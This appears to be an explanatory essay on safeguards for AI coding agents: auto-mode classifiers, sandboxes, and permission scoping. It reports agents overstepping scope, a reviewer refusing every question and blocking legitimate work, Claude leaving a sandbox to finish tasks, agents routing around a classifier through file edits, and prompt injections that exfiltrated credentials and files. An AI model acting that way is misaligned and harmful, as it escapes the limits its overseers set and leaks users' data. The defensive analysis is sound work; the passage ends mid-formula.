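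Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

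Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they are weak evidence about sessions in general. Suppose serious harm occurs in ten of every 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety system flags all ten. If it flags 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions in total, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer and contain more to flag, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes are equally safe. Auto mode was also optional at the time, and users may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier.

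### Requests with unclear limits

An independent test produced a far higher miss rate. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine maintenance such as deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and clearing out stored files. One request asks the agent to cancel "my stale job" for a particular ticket. Vaguer versions give a range of tickets or drop the word "my". For each request, a fixed policy determines which items the agent may change, and an action that affects any other item is out of scope. Items with similar names that belong to someone else sit beside the permitted ones.

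Claude attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were out of scope. Auto mode let 115 of those through, a miss rate of 81%.

| Actions | Out of scope | Of these, missed | Within scope | Of these, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by the classifier | 91 | 64 (70%) | 69 | 22 (32%) |
| File edits never sent to it | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All | 142 | 115 (81%) | 111 | 22 (20%) |

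The file edits got through because the classifier didn't check edits to files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting a stored object, it edited the file in that folder that listed those items. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent wasn't trying to evade review and had used the most readily available tool. The exemption is based on the assumption that files in a project folder are ordinary code, which someone will look at before it takes effect. It still applied in the later version of Claude Code that *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested. Outside testers have also found gaps in AI laboratories' monitoring of their own agents.

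Without the file edits, the miss rate is still 70%. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, which Ji and colleagues say isn't directly comparable. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work, and in each one someone had recognised that the agent had overstepped. AmPermBench was designed to put permitted and forbidden items side by side, so more than half of the agent's actions were out of scope. The test is also small, with one model, four simulated settings and one run per request. A language model labelled the actions, and a human checker agreed with 44 of 50 labels.

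A later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), suggests that many of these misses were unavoidable. The researchers gave the same requests to newer versions of Claude Code, to Codex and to Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. The agents' automatic reviewers missed 54%, 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions respectively. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned. For instance, one user asked an agent to remove old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose, and the answer key allowed removing only the user's own. A careful human reviewer with the same information would presumably have struggled too.

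Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating its limits. On the same recorded actions, misses fell to between 8% and 26%, and the reviewers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. The agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs with the limits stated. These results are a best case because the added sentences came from the answer key and were complete and correct, which users' own instructions often aren't.

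Using a stronger model as the reviewer helped much less. Misses didn't fall for Codex or Qwen Code. They fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24 for Claude Code, but the stronger model refused every second-stage question, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. In another set of tasks, the same change raised the number of legitimate actions blocked from 23 to 134 out of 224.

A reviewer that judges each action on its merits can approve actions that exceed clear limits. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, then approved 16 of them, nearly always on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible. A permission system wouldn't have made those exceptions. Once someone has written down that the agent may delete only one user's files, it may be simpler to give the agent credentials that work only on those files.

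Agents could also ask when a request is unclear, but they tend to guess. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents maintenance tasks with varying amounts of detail and no approval step. In 56% to 68% of the runs in which an agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required.

### When the user's own request is harmful

Stating the limits of a request works only if the user's wishes are a reliable guide. They weren't in Anthropic's phishing exercise, where an employee pasted in a harmful prompt from an email that looked like a colleague's request for help. Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

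Anthropic points out that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. Manual approval would have been a weak safeguard, because the approval request would have gone to the employee who had just fallen for the email. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment could have stopped the theft.

Auto mode now has a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, whatever the user says, and sending secrets to an outside address is one of them. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. However, the classifier still has to recognise that an upload would send secrets to an outside address.

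### What judgement adds to a boundary

Unlike a boundary, a reviewer can judge whether an action fits the request. Anthropic reports two cases from its own offices in which the classifier stopped Claude. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the other, it tried to shut down processes across about two thousand groups of containers and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Stopping processes and uploading files are ordinary parts of the job, and the credentials that let an agent cancel its user's computing job may also let it cancel a colleague's.

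Much of what people want from oversight is to catch mistakes that even a perfect sandbox wouldn't prevent. Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

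People may notice such problems more readily by following the work as a whole than by checking single commands. According to Anthropic, experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Users also reject 39% of plans. Together, these findings suggest that human attention may be more useful on plans and finished work than on permission prompts. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise, the agent may do the same thing with a different command.

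## Sandboxes: limits on files, processes and networks

If a user refuses one command, an agent may get the same result with another. A sandbox instead limits what any command can do, an approach computer scientists were already developing in the early 1970s.

### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives private data to a program that someone else owns. The program may do its job badly, or it may pass the data to its owner. If it does the job badly, the customer can point to the wrong output as evidence, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem, and wanted a solution that holds for any program, including one that its owner wrote to leak data. He was willing to accept that some honest programs might stop working under confinement.

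Data can leave through storage, when the program writes something that the program's owner can read later. It can also leave through what Lampson called a legitimate channel, an output the program has to produce anyway. Lampson's example is the bill for the service, since the amount charged can encode a few bits of the customer's data. Data can also leave through covert channels, which nobody meant to carry information. For instance, a program affects how fast the whole machine runs, and another program can measure that.

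Forbidding a program to call any other program would confine it, but this is impractical because almost every program needs the operating system. Lampson therefore proposed a weaker rule: anything a confined program calls must be either confined as well or trusted. For the legitimate and covert channels, Lampson added "masking", in which the customer determines what goes into the channel. For example, if the customer works out the bill from published prices, the program can't hide a message in it. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who thought that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones would slow the system unreasonably.

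Security engineers call the ideal mechanism for enforcing such rules a reference monitor. It checks every attempt by a program to reach a file, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces the requirements from NIST's catalogue of security controls: the monitor must check every access, be tamperproof, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. The last requirement matters because a huge mechanism might meet the other two without anyone being able to confirm it.

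Many current agents are poorly isolated. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four open-source assistants that can read their users' files, run commands and install add-ons. In all four, the code that controls access to files runs with the same privileges as the code that handles incoming text. Some of the security rules are only instructions to the language model, which later text can override. One of the four, NemoClaw, runs the whole agent inside a sandbox, which Pirch and colleagues think deals with most of their concerns about unsandboxed tools.

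### One file write and one network request

Suppose the agent repairing the invoicing program runs its tests in Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands. The tests write a log file and download a missing library.

Before a command starts, Claude Code compares the command's text with the user's permission rules. If the user has chosen the sandbox's auto-allow mode, Claude Code starts most commands without asking, within limits it sets using operating system features.

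To write the log, the tests must make a system call, a request to the kernel, which is the core of the operating system. The kernel checks whether the sandbox's rules allow writing to the log's location. According to Anthropic, the default rules allow writing in the project folder, a temporary folder and any other folders the user has added. The log belongs in the project folder, so the kernel allows the write. If a test tried to write to the folder holding the user's photographs, the kernel would block it and return an error. The same rules apply to every program that the tests start.

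The download can reach the network only through a proxy, a program that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox to relay network traffic. On Linux, the command runs in a separate network space with no connection to the user's network, and on a Mac the operating system blocks direct connections by default. The download tool gives the proxy the name of the library's server, and the proxy looks for it in a list of allowed domains, which starts empty. With manual approvals, the command waits while the user decides whether to allow the server. In auto mode, Claude instead names the servers a command needs, and the classifier reviews them together with the command. The classifier's approval lasts only until the command ends.

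A tool that doesn't use the proxy can't connect at all, even to an allowed server. This may annoy people who work with databases, because most database software doesn't use proxies. But it also means that software the designers forgot about gets no connection instead of an unfiltered one.

So the kernel can control the file write alone, but for the download it only blocks routes that bypass the proxy, and the proxy controls which servers can be reached. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox that divides the work this way. The kernel enforces the rules a user can set in advance, such as which folders are writable. A supervising program handles decisions that depend on what the confined program is doing, such as which address it is contacting. If neither can decide reliably, the sandbox refuses the request.

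A supervisor has to guard against a program that changes its request after the check. Sandlock's supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, so later changes have no effect. This raised the round-trip time for a short message from 20 to 55 microseconds in Wang and Zheng's tests. The added delay would be negligible for an agent, since a call to a language model takes a tenth of a second or more.

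Claude Code's sandbox doesn't meet the first requirement for a reference monitor if it is meant to confine the whole agent. It covers shell commands, but Claude's own tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead, and local tool servers run with the user's full access. The sandbox is also off by default. Even when it is turned on, Claude Code by default runs commands without it if a component is missing, and when a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may try to rerun it outside, subject to the usual approvals. Administrators can make the sandbox compulsory and disable both fallbacks. For unattended work without permission checks, Anthropic tells users to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a similar wrapper.

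### What a sandbox shares with the computer around it

Sandboxes differ in how much of the host, the computer they run on, they leave within the confined program's reach.

| Type | What it isolates | What it shares with the host | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Chosen files, connections and system calls | The kernel, which the program still calls directly | Rules that someone has to fit to each program |
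| Container with its own kernel layer | Files, processes and the program's system calls | The kernel, through a restricted set of calls | Slower system calls; some missing features |
| Virtual machine | A complete operating system with its own kernel | The hardware and the software that runs the virtual machine | Memory and a full start-up |

In a process sandbox or an ordinary container, the host's kernel both enforces the rules and handles the program's requests. A program that triggers a bug in the kernel may therefore get past the rules.

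An open-source tool called gVisor puts a second kernel between the confined program and the host's kernel. This inner kernel reimplements much of Linux and handles the program's system calls itself. If the program asks for its own process number, for example, the inner kernel looks it up in its own table without involving the host's kernel. Some requests do need the host. A separate helper process manages the container's files and supplies access to them, and the inner kernel may make its own request to read one, but it never passes the program's request through unchanged. gVisor's developers say that an attacker would have to exploit both kernels, which share no code, to break out. However, programs can't use Linux features that the inner kernel lacks, and gVisor may perform poorly with programs that make many system calls.

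A virtual machine goes further by running a full guest operating system on simulated hardware. gVisor's introduction to its security calls virtual machines the gold standard of isolation, but gVisor's *Security Model* warns against assuming that virtualisation alone makes a system safer. The software that simulates the hardware can have serious bugs too. The choice of sandbox matters even without an attacker. Anthropic reports that Claude models have sometimes left a sandbox to finish a task.

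On Wang and Zheng's machine, a trivial command took about 6 milliseconds in Sandlock and 44 times as long, roughly a quarter of a second, in the container system Docker. An agent that ran 40 commands a minute, each in a new container, would spend about ten seconds of every minute waiting for containers to start. An operator can instead keep one container open for the whole session, so that this delay occurs only once. Sandlock's security depends on the host's kernel having no exploitable flaws, and Wang and Zheng recommend a small virtual machine for hostile code from many different customers.

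Cursor, which makes a coding tool, faced the same choice on Macs. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by the company's engineers Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, explains that containers would have limited agents to Linux programs, while virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory. Cursor chose Seatbelt, the Mac's built-in process sandbox, although it has been officially obsolete since 2016. Claude Code also uses Seatbelt.

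Covert channels remain a problem for all of these designs. gVisor relies on the host and the hardware to stop attacks that exploit side effects of the processor, and Sandlock does not aim to stop them. This seems a reasonable priority for a coding agent, because an agent that misreads its task or obeys a malicious web page has much simpler ways to send data out.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

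Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which introduced the Claude Code sandbox in October 2025, argues that a sandbox must limit both file and network access. An agent with unrestricted network access can send out any secret file it can read. Limiting only the network also fails, because an agent that can write anywhere can alter programs or settings that are later used outside the sandbox, where the network limit doesn't apply.

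By default, sandboxed commands can write to only a few folders but can read most of the computer, including files that hold passwords and keys, unless the user blocks access. The network limit then keeps those files private. If a developer adds a large file-sharing site to the allowed domains to install one library, commands may be able to send any readable file to that site. Anthropic advises users who loosen one limit to check that they haven't undone the other.

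One remedy is to let commands use secrets without holding them. Claude Code can give a command a placeholder instead of a real access token, and the proxy substitutes the real token only in requests to servers that the user has approved for that token.

Another approach is to divide the job so that no part has access to both the data and the network. In Sandlock, a user can connect several confined programs in a chain and give each its own limits. One program might read private records without network access and pass only a summary to the next, which has network access but can't open the records. The sandbox enforces this division but doesn't check what passes along the chain. If malicious text took over the first program, it could pass on the records themselves instead of a summary. Someone still has to design the division so that the data passing between the parts is harmless, and for some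 jobs that may be impossible.

### Isolation and the user's ability to judge

Anthropic uses a different design for each of three products, and the differences depend largely on what it can expect the user to judge.

In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. No code runs on the user's computer, so nobody needs to decide whether a command is safe for that computer. The container mainly protects Anthropic's systems and separates its customers from one another. But Claude can't work in the user's own folders, and the container's files last for only one session.

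Claude Code runs on the developer's machine, where the files and tools are. Anthropic first relied on developers to approve its actions, reasoning that they can read commands and know what they do. Approval fatigue appeared within weeks. Anthropic then added a process sandbox that lets Claude work largely without interruption, and permission prompts fell by 84% in internal use.

At that rate, a session that would have produced 50 prompts produces eight. Fewer prompts may help people stay alert, since the testers in Anthropic's planted-command study caught less as a session went on. But they missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start. The 84% is a reduction in interruptions rather than harm, and the safety benefit comes from the actions the sandbox blocks.

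Cursor's agents also run freely inside a sandbox and ask when they need to leave it, most often to use the internet. Betts and colleagues report that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. This isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's figure, which counts permission prompts. Cursor's figure may also reflect differences between users, since about a third of requests on supported systems ran in the sandbox and those may not have been typical.

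In Cursor's tests, agents often repeated a blocked command without asking for more access. They recovered much better after Cursor changed the error messages to name the limit that had blocked the command.

Claude Cowork is for office workers, many of whom couldn't say whether a command that finds and deletes temporary files is safe. Anthropic concluded that the boundary for these users should be absolute and always on. Cowork therefore runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine can reach only the files in Claude's own settings folder and a folder that the user selects. Users can choose a folder without knowing any commands, and they can make it read-only or allow changes but no deletions.

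In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no component outside it could grant an exception. In Claude Code, by contrast, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command has to run inside, so a tired user can let a command run outside it with one click. But when the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working altogether. Anthropic then moved the part that communicates with the model outside and kept code execution inside, so Claude can now help the user fix the fault. Anthropic also moved local tool servers outside, partly because they were hard to audit in the virtual machine. The user or an administrator now has to decide whether to trust each server.

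Anthropic's principle is to match the strength of isolation to "the user's capacity for oversight". That is sensible for office workers, but oversight also requires the user to read what the agent is doing. The testers in the planted-command study were doing coding work, and many could presumably have recognised the danger if they had read closely. A developer who leaves an agent running overnight isn't reading at all. On this evidence, developers often need a boundary as firm as the one around Cowork.

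### When data leaves through an approved address

Of the three designs, the firmest was the one that let an attacker take files through an approved address. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) reported on 14 January 2026 that the security firm PromptArmor had found the weakness.

In this case, hidden instructions made Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The virtual machine's isolation never failed, and the network filter correctly enforced its list of allowed destinations.

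The list controlled which service received the data but not whose account. Cowork needs Anthropic's service to run the model, but that service also stores files for anyone with an account key. By allowing the address so that Cowork could run the model, Anthropic had also allowed it for file storage. Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist entry as permission to use every function that an agent can reach at that address.

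In Lampson's terms, the files left through a legitimate channel. Cowork needs its connection to the model, just as a business needs to send bills. The repair also resembles masking, because requests must now carry the virtual machine's own token and the agent no longer chooses the account. Anthropic put the new filter inside the virtual machine because its servers can't tell Cowork's requests apart from those of any other customer's program.

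Anthropic also took the case as a warning about custom components, since it had written the original filter itself, while the standard isolation software had worked. That may be good advice in general, but it doesn't explain this failure, because a widely used filter with the same list of destinations would also have let the upload through. The three requirements for a reference monitor wouldn't have helped either, because they concern how well a mechanism enforces a rule, not whether the rule is right.

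The number of entries in an allowlist is a poor measure of how tightly it restricts an agent. A single entry for a site that hosts software may let the agent download a library and also publish a company's customer list. Reviewers therefore have to consider what an agent could do at each address, including with someone else's account.

Rules about what an agent may do at an address can be narrower than rules about which addresses it may reach. Sandlock can limit web requests by type and by the part of a site they go to, so it could allow downloads from a site while blocking uploads. The filter can read encrypted requests only if the confined program accepts a certificate from the sandbox. Claude Code's cloud version has a proxy for git, which developers use to share code. Before attaching the real credentials, the proxy checks, for example, that the agent is sending changes only to the agreed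 branch of the project. For each such rule, someone has to understand the service behind the address and keep up as it adds functions.

### Lost visibility and files that outlast the sandbox

Companies commonly install security software on employees' computers to detect suspicious behaviour. When security teams evaluated Cowork, they found that this software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, because the isolation that confined Claude also blocked the software. It detected only a single process, whatever Claude was doing.

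Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. The logs may not reveal much either. If malicious text leads an agent to send data through a permitted service, the log records a successful, authorised request. As Lampson pointed out, a leak leaves the customer nothing to complain about. Such leaks make it harder to meet the fifth condition for replacing checks, that someone notices a broken assumption in time. Isolation doesn't have to reduce visibility. gVisor, for example, includes a monitoring feature that can help detect a compromised program inside the sandbox. But the operator has to plan for this monitoring, because the tools already on the host won't provide it.

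The other difficulty is that files outlast the session that made them. A project folder can contain code that a developer might later run and settings that software reads automatically. If a sandboxed agent could change Claude Code's settings, the next session might start with permissions that nobody had approved. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks changes to these settings files, even in folders where the agent can otherwise write, and Cursor's does much the same. Anthropic also offers a separate wrapper for the whole program, but on Linux the wrapper's list of protected files may miss folders that the agent creates during a session. Anthropic tells users to review those folders, and any others they left writable, after unattended runs.

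An agent may also process a project's files before the user has said whether to trust the project. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that caused Claude Code to do this. An attacker who had prepared the project could run code on the user's computer before the trust question appeared. Anthropic now delays reading a project's settings until the user has answered.

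An agent's memory raises the same problem less visibly. Lampson started by requiring that a confined program keep nothing between uses. The temporary container on Anthropic's servers comes close to this, but many agents keep notes about their users and projects to be more useful. If malicious instructions get into those notes, the agent reads them again in every later session, even if each session runs in a new sandbox.

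Sandlock can hold back a program's changes to files until the program finishes, so that the user can inspect them and then apply or discard them. It can't hold back network requests, which take effect as soon as the program sends them.

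## Permission scoping: limits on what an agent is authorised to do

A sandbox can block an agent's connection to a company's billing system. If it allows the connection, the billing system has to enforce any finer limits by checking each request against the permissions attached to the agent's credentials.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The usual rule for choosing permissions is the principle of least privilege, which comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) summarises the principle as saying that every person or program should hold only the permissions its job requires. A bookkeeping program without permission to change salaries can't change them by accident, and a thief who takes it over can't use it to change them either.

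Least privilege doesn't prevent misuse of the permissions a job requires. A confused deputy is a program that someone else tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Android phones, in which an app without permission to see the phone's location gets the location through the system settings app, which has that permission. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) traces such failures to a confusion between designation and authority. The deputy supplies whatever the requester names without checking whether the requester is entitled to it.

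Agents make least privilege harder because nobody knows in advance which permissions a job will need. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, compare agents with phone apps. An app usually does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, and others can analyse the code to check that list. An agent's needs depend on what the user types. If the user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the agent only needs permission to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent's needs change, and by then it may have read text written by strangers. Clearing the agent's memory before working out the new permissions would be secure, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

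Agents also make confused deputies more likely, because anyone who can put text in front of an agent can try to use its authority. Developers can't solve this by making agents ignore every instruction they read. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a tool's documentation is supposed to change what an agent does, and that an agent summarising one issue may be right to look up another issue that the first depends on.

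Agents can't be relied on to limit themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose a tool with more privilege than the task required in over 30% of cases.

### Scoping one task

Suppose the invoicing program's wrong totals overcharged 40 customers in March, and the company asks an agent to refund them. The easiest way is to let the agent use the billing clerk's login, but that login may also allow it to delete invoices, change bank details and refund anyone. An administrator could narrow this in six steps:

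1. Give the agent its own account. The logs then show which actions were the agent's, and the administrator can close the account without locking out the clerk.
2. Issue a credential that lasts 15 minutes and renews itself while the job runs, so that a stolen copy soon stops working.
3. Name the resources, which here are the March invoices and the 40 customers' accounts.
4. Set the permitted operations. The agent may read invoices and create refunds, but it may not edit invoices or change the bank details that refunds go to.
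5. Limit amounts and rates. No refund may exceed the invoice it corrects, the total may not exceed $3,000, and the agent may issue at most 20 refunds an hour, which gives somebody time to notice a run of mistakes.
6. End the permission when the job ends or at six o'clock, whichever comes first. After that, the credential no longer renews.

Microsoft's *least privilege for ai agents identity access and tool binding* (2026) warns that an agent without a managed identity and limits tied to its role may read or change sensitive data it was not meant to access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds limits on what a service returns and on what an agent may pass to a helper agent. The refund agent needs to see payment amounts but not card numbers, and a helper that only calculates totals doesn't need permission to issue refunds.

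The agent can still refund one of the 40 customers the wrong amount, so somebody has to check the refund amounts. But the worst case is now $3,000 paid to real customers.

Many agents have much looser limits. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* audited agent frameworks and found that they let developers choose which tools an agent has, but by default don't check whether a particular call is authorised. An agent with a refund tool could therefore refund anybody.

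### Permissions for the agent or for the task

Noyan writes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies typically give an agent a fixed set of credentials at setup, covering every tool its role might need. A customer-service agent could then issue refunds even while answering a question about opening hours. If the company instead ties permissions to the task, the agent can issue refunds only during refund jobs. Noyan argues that this protects the company however cleverly an agent reasons, because an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have. Google's security engineers also want permissions to follow the current task and the user's intent.

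The difficulty is that someone has to work out the permissions for every task. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* argues against policies written for single tasks because users won't write a precise policy for each request, and a language model may write a wrong one. The paper instead recommends rules that apply to everything a specialised agent does, such as never cancelling a flight that the customer has already taken. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a request may be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may ask for broader permissions than the user intended.

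A company can combine the two approaches by setting a fixed ceiling for the agent's role and granting narrower permissions for each task. A mistake in the narrower permissions then can't take the agent above the ceiling. Noyan's design includes ceilings of this kind. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) sets a ceiling for each task of a coding agent before the agent reads anything in the code repository, so a malicious file there can't influence the ceiling. Helper agents can receive only permissions under the same ceiling. The drawback is that the agent may discover only after reading the code that it has a legitimate need for a permission above the ceiling, and then it has to ask for it or do without.

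### Progent, MiniScope and CaMeL

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) compares every tool call with a list of rules about the tool's name and arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes these rules for each task, and the system uses formal logic to control how they change.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The model first writes a policy based only on the request, which allows the agent to search for that email and do nothing else. The email asks for a summary of recent emails to be sent to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model then proposes rules that let the agent read emails, look up the user's Slack name and send Slack messages. Once the agent has found the name, the model narrows the Slack messaging rule to allow messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains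 a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. The agent tries to obey, but Progent blocks the call because no rule allows the agent to send email.

Before a new policy takes effect, a program called a solver compares it with the old one. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that a policy *P* allows, a new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

which means that it allows nothing the old policy blocked. Any other change needs approval. The agent's permissions therefore can't grow without approval, even if an attacker fools the model that writes the policies. This guarantee doesn't cover the initial policy, which may already be too broad.

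Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a collection of everyday tasks containing prompt injections. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. But the system approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the guarantee had no effect and the 1.0% reflects how well the model wrote the policies. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so a reviewer would see few requests, but those may be hard to judge. If an attacker had forged Alice's email, the proposal to allow Slack messages would have looked the same.

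*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses permissions that online services already define. Many services follow OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an app access to an account without revealing the password. OAuth divides access into scopes, such as read-only access to a calendar. In MiniScope, each scope has a weight, which is higher if the scope permits more kinds of call. The agent submits a plan, and a solver finds the set of scopes with the lowest total weight that covers every call in it. The user can grant a new scope once, for the session or permanently, or refuse it. MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials and attaches them only to calls within the granted scopes.

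Suppose an agent is answering an email that contains an instruction to delete the message afterwards. If the agent adds this step to its plan, MiniScope asks the user for permission to delete messages, and the user can refuse. MiniScope guarantees that no call runs outside the scopes the user has granted. It doesn't prevent misuse within a scope, so an agent with permission to send email can send it to the wrong person. It also relies on the user's answers. When Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user. Approval fatigue could easily return at the upper end of that range.

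A task may also have more than one "smallest" set of permissions. Two sets may each be enough although neither contains the other, and then the choice depends on how the designers measure size. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope doesn't discuss whether its answer is unique. Measuring size by counting kinds of call can be misleading. For example, MiniScope treats Google Calendar's scope for reading public events as equivalent to its scope for reading the user's own events, because both permit the same calls.

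CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses the confused deputy problem more directly by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A separate, quarantined model extracts values, such as a date or an address, from emails, web pages and other untrusted material. An instruction hidden in that material can change a value but can't add a step to the program. The software that runs the program labels each value with its source and who may read it, and checks these labels whenever the program calls a tool.

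CaMeL's guarantees about a tool call depend on the policy for that tool. An example policy in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) requires the subject and body of an email to be trusted, which guarantees that untrusted text can't affect either. The policy doesn't cover the recipient, so unless another rule does, a harmless message could still go to an address from a malicious web page. The labels record where a value came from, not whether it is true, so if a user asks the agent to pay whatever an invoice says, somebody still has to decide whether to trust the invoice.

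The separation also rules out some useful work. A planner that never reads Alice's email can't plan tasks described in it. Christodorescu and colleagues note that the design assumes tools with a clear meaning, such as "send email", and that an agent that works by clicking on a screen has no such tools. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that information can still leak through the timing of actions, one of the covert channels that Lampson described in 1973.

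### How many requirements fixed rules can enforce

All three systems enforce their rules reliably, so their usefulness depends largely on how often a rule can express what people want to prevent. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* provides the best available test of this. It took policies for three specialised agents and judged whether ordinary program code could enforce each requirement.

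| Agent | Requirements | Enforceable by fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| In-car voice assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records assistant | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| All | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Simple methods, such as having the software check that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it, were enough for 95% of the enforceable requirements. Only five requirements needed more elaborate software that tracks the order of actions or the flow of information.

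Fixed rules couldn't enforce four kinds of requirement. Some concerned tone, such as a medical assistant staying neutral. Some prohibited the agent from making things up, and some required it to follow a procedure, such as asking for the customer's details before the details of the trip. The rest depended on common sense. For instance, the airline's agent shouldn't offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and someone has to judge what counts as asking. The researchers suggest a cruder rule that code could enforce, which blocks the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This would presumably block most customers who want compensation, because they would word their request differently.

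The 74% probably overstates how often a rule about access or quantity captures the harm. It includes requirements that the software meets by displaying a fixed message or by asking the user to confirm, and a confirmation depends on the user's judgement. Checks on the tool call alone covered 81%, 65% and 47% of the enforceable requirements for the three agents, or about 61 of the 126 requirements overall (48%). The true figure for agents like these is therefore probably between a half and three-quarters, although the researchers consider 74% a lower bound because they may have missed some enforcement methods. These percentages give every requirement equal weight, so a rule about tone counts as much as a rule against cancelling a stranger's ticket.

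The share may well be lower for general-purpose agents. The researchers reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security, and found that 61% had no stated requirements and another 24% had only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe". Only five had checkable rules covering everything an agent does, and all five were for specialised agents. Even the medical policy in the table came mostly from a language model, because the original benchmark had none. Nobody has a comparable figure for coding agents, whose tasks are much more open-ended.

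Where a fixed rule is possible, enforcing it works much better than just telling the agent about it. The agents in the study had the rules in their instructions, but without enforcement they broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of tasks. The rate was highest when a simulated user tried to make them break one. For the airline agent, replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 reduced the rate from 52% to 20%, while enforcement reduced it to zero by design. The agents also completed slightly more tasks with enforcement, perhaps because the error messages explained why a call had failed and they could then try something permitted.

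### When harmless permissions combine

Rules that check one agent's calls can miss harms that involve several agents. For example, one phone app might be able to read the user's email password but not use the internet, while another can use the internet but not read the password. If they cooperate, they can send the password to a stranger. A company that runs dozens of agents may have many such pairs without knowing it.

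Parisel proposes a way to look for them. In one example, a requesting agent can write market-risk reports, add evidence to a review queue, and read a restricted file once it has approval. A deciding agent reads the queue and records whether to approve access to the file. Neither agent's permissions look dangerous, but together they let the requesting agent supply the evidence for a decision about its own access. If that evidence is misleading or contains hidden instructions, the deciding agent may become a confused deputy.

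To find such pairs, Parisel represents the company as a tree, with the whole company at the top, then divisions and departments, and individual resources at the bottom. The distance between two resources is

*F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1),

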